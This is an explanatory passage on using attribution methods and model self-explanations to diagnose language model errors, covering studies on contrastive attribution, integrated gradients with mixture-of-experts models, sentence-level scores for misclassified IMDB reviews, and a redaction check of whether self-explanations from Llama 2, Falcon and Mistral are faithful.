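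Two other tests don't rely on a person to interpret a heatmap. In the first, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures until the error token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients, so the high-scoring tokens did include words that the mistakes depended on. However, the new first choice didn't have to be correct, and the paper gives no figure for masking tokens at random.

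The second test compared models of different sizes on the same IFEval failures. The instruction words counted towards the right token when a larger model ranked that token higher, but the scores changed very little when the larger model repeated the mistake. Part of this result is automatic, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference and must shift when it does. The more informative finding is that the shift reached the instruction words as well as the model's own preceding words.

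### What carries over to classification

Contrastive attribution is simpler to apply to classification than to text generation, which all four benchmarks test. The two tokens to compare are the predicted label and the gold label, so no search is needed, and neither is the rule that excluded most of the model failures in Tan and colleagues' study. But an analysis of all misclassified texts would also include the kind of harder mistakes that this rule excluded, so heatmaps might explain a smaller share of the errors.

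An instruction such as "no commas" depends on one or two words, whereas the evidence for a film review's verdict may be spread over many sentences. Without a gold label, a developer can only compare the model's two most probable labels. The attribution scores then show which words favor one label over the other, but not which label is right.

Attribution is also harder when a model writes more than a label, because each token becomes input for the next. Nguyen warns against the "self-attribution fallacy" of concluding from high scores on the model's own words that the prompt did not matter. In one example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". For the token "noir", the highest scores fall on "Le chien est" because those words make an adjective likely, but they don't explain why the adjective means black.

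Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain each token in the answers that OLMoE, an open language model, gave to 120 factual questions. Of the total attribution, 29% fell on the model's own earlier words, 25% on the question, 10% on the system prompt, and 36% on formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the model's earlier words fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt words changed.

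The fallacy can arise when a model reasons before it answers, but not when it answers with a single label token, because then it has no earlier words of its own. Suppose a model writes "the tone is sarcastic" and then labels a review negative. The highest attribution score for the label may fall on "sarcastic", a word that isn't in the review. To learn which words of the review suggested sarcasm, a developer would have to compute attribution scores for the token "sarcastic" instead of the label.

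Tan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning on every benchmark except GAIA2. When they switched it on for 21 IFEval failures, they reached the same judgement for 16. In one of the other five, the model produced an endless answer, and in the remaining four, the tokens to compare had changed.

Nguyen also warns about completeness, the property that the scores from integrated gradients add up to the change in the logit between the baseline and the real input. Developers can use it to check that the method has run correctly. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly as the method moves from the baseline to the real input, and the derivatives don't capture the jump. On 60 questions, the typical gap between the summed scores and the true change in the logit was 56% of that change with 20 steps,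 121% with 50 and 47% with 200.

Keeping the sub-networks that the model used for the real input reduced the gap to 17% at 200 steps. Even with the gap, the ranking of words beat random rankings on 91% of the tokens in a deletion test, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to how well the ranking did.

### Two misclassified film reviews

In *Progressive Inference*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024) used language models with a classification head. Such a model processes text from left to right, so the head can give a prediction after every sentence with almost no extra computation. Their simpler method scores each sentence by how much it changes the prediction. If the logit for "positive" is 0.4 after the first sentence and 1.1 after the second, the second sentence scores +0.7. Their other method, which needs more computation, repeats this with parts of the text masked and combines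 the results into approximate Shapley values.

Kariyappa and colleagues show two negative IMDB reviews that GPT-2 had classified as positive, with sentence scores from eight methods. A reader could catch the mistake if the heatmap marked the negative sentences as opposing the prediction. The table shows whether each method did this. It also gives the result of a test on 500 IMDB reviews. In this test, they started with a fully masked review and restored its sentences, beginning with those the method rated as the strongest evidence against the correct class. A lower figure means the correct class stayed improbable for longer, so the method was better at finding opposing sentences.

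| Method | Opposing sentences in the two reviews | Test on 500 reviews (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| attention, last layer | none | 0.839 |
| attention combined with gradients | none | 0.761 |
| gradient times input | inconsistent with sentiment | 0.793 |
| layer-wise relevance propagation | inconsistent with sentiment | 0.795 |
| integrated gradients | inconsistent with sentiment | 0.815 |
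| Kernel SHAP | consistent with sentiment | 0.688 |
| sentence-by-sentence change | consistent with sentiment | 0.698 |
| the same, with masking | consistent with sentiment | 0.613 |
| random | not shown | 0.863 |

One heatmap can therefore show no evidence against a wrong prediction, while another heatmap for the same prediction marks the negative sentences. Kariyappa and colleagues conclude that the methods in the second group, which include their own two, are the most helpful when a model is wrong.

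They assume that the model understood each sentence as a person would, which is doubtful for a review that it misclassified. In another misclassified review shown in the paper, the reviewer complains that a film about a famous Edinburgh terrier used the wrong breed, and asks how anyone could do this to "such a wonderful story". If GPT-2 treated "wonderful" as praise, a faithful heatmap should mark that complaint as support for "positive", which would look wrong to a reader but would explain the error.

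The test on 500 reviews is better evidence of faithfulness, but it has weaknesses. GPT-2 classifies about 94% of IMDB reviews correctly, so few of the 500 were misclassified. The test masks sentences, which may favor the three best methods because they compute their scores by masking text or using only part of it. For gradient times input and relevance propagation, Kariyappa and colleagues used the L2 norm in this test because it gave better results, but a score that is never negative cannot show that a sentence counts against the prediction. They also did not test the heatmaps with readers, so it is unknown whether the better ones would help people notice errors.

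### Asking the model for its important words

A developer can ask a language model which words mattered instead of computing scores. Many users of commercial models have no alternative, since they can see the model's replies but not its gradients. But the answer is also generated text, so the model may list sensible words even if they did not influence its prediction.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, devised a check that requires only the model's replies. They asked the model to list the most important words in a text, those without which nobody could determine the sentiment. A program replaced these words with "redacted". In a new conversation, the model classified the altered text, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. The list passed the check if the model could no longer determine the sentiment.

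The new conversation matters because the model might otherwise give the expected answer just to be consistent with what it had said before. Madsen and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. In one, the model redacted the important words itself. In the other, it edited the text to reverse its own prediction, and the edit passed if the prediction did change.

Madsen and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters on film reviews, two sets of reading-comprehension questions, and a task similar to SNLI. No kind of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. For film reviews, the most faithful explanations were edited texts from Llama 2, word lists from Mistral, and redacted texts from the 40-billion-parameter Falcon. The largest Llama 2 model gave faithful word lists on the SNLI-like task and one set of questions, but not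 on film reviews. Changing the wording of the prompts did not alter these findings. The researchers conclude that users should not trust such explanations in general.

A failed check doesn't prove that the listed words had no influence, because the list may have left out other words that support the same verdict. A passed check is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could pass by imitating people. If it lists the words a person would list and answers "unknown" where a person would, its two replies will be consistent even if other words produced the original prediction.

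Those models date from 2023, and results for newer ones may differ. Madsen and colleagues also left out every text that the models had misclassified, so their results don't show whether a model can identify the words that caused its mistakes. A developer could run the same check on an error. For example, if a model classifies a review describing a film as "never dull" as negative and lists "dull", redacting that word would show whether the wrong answer depended on it.
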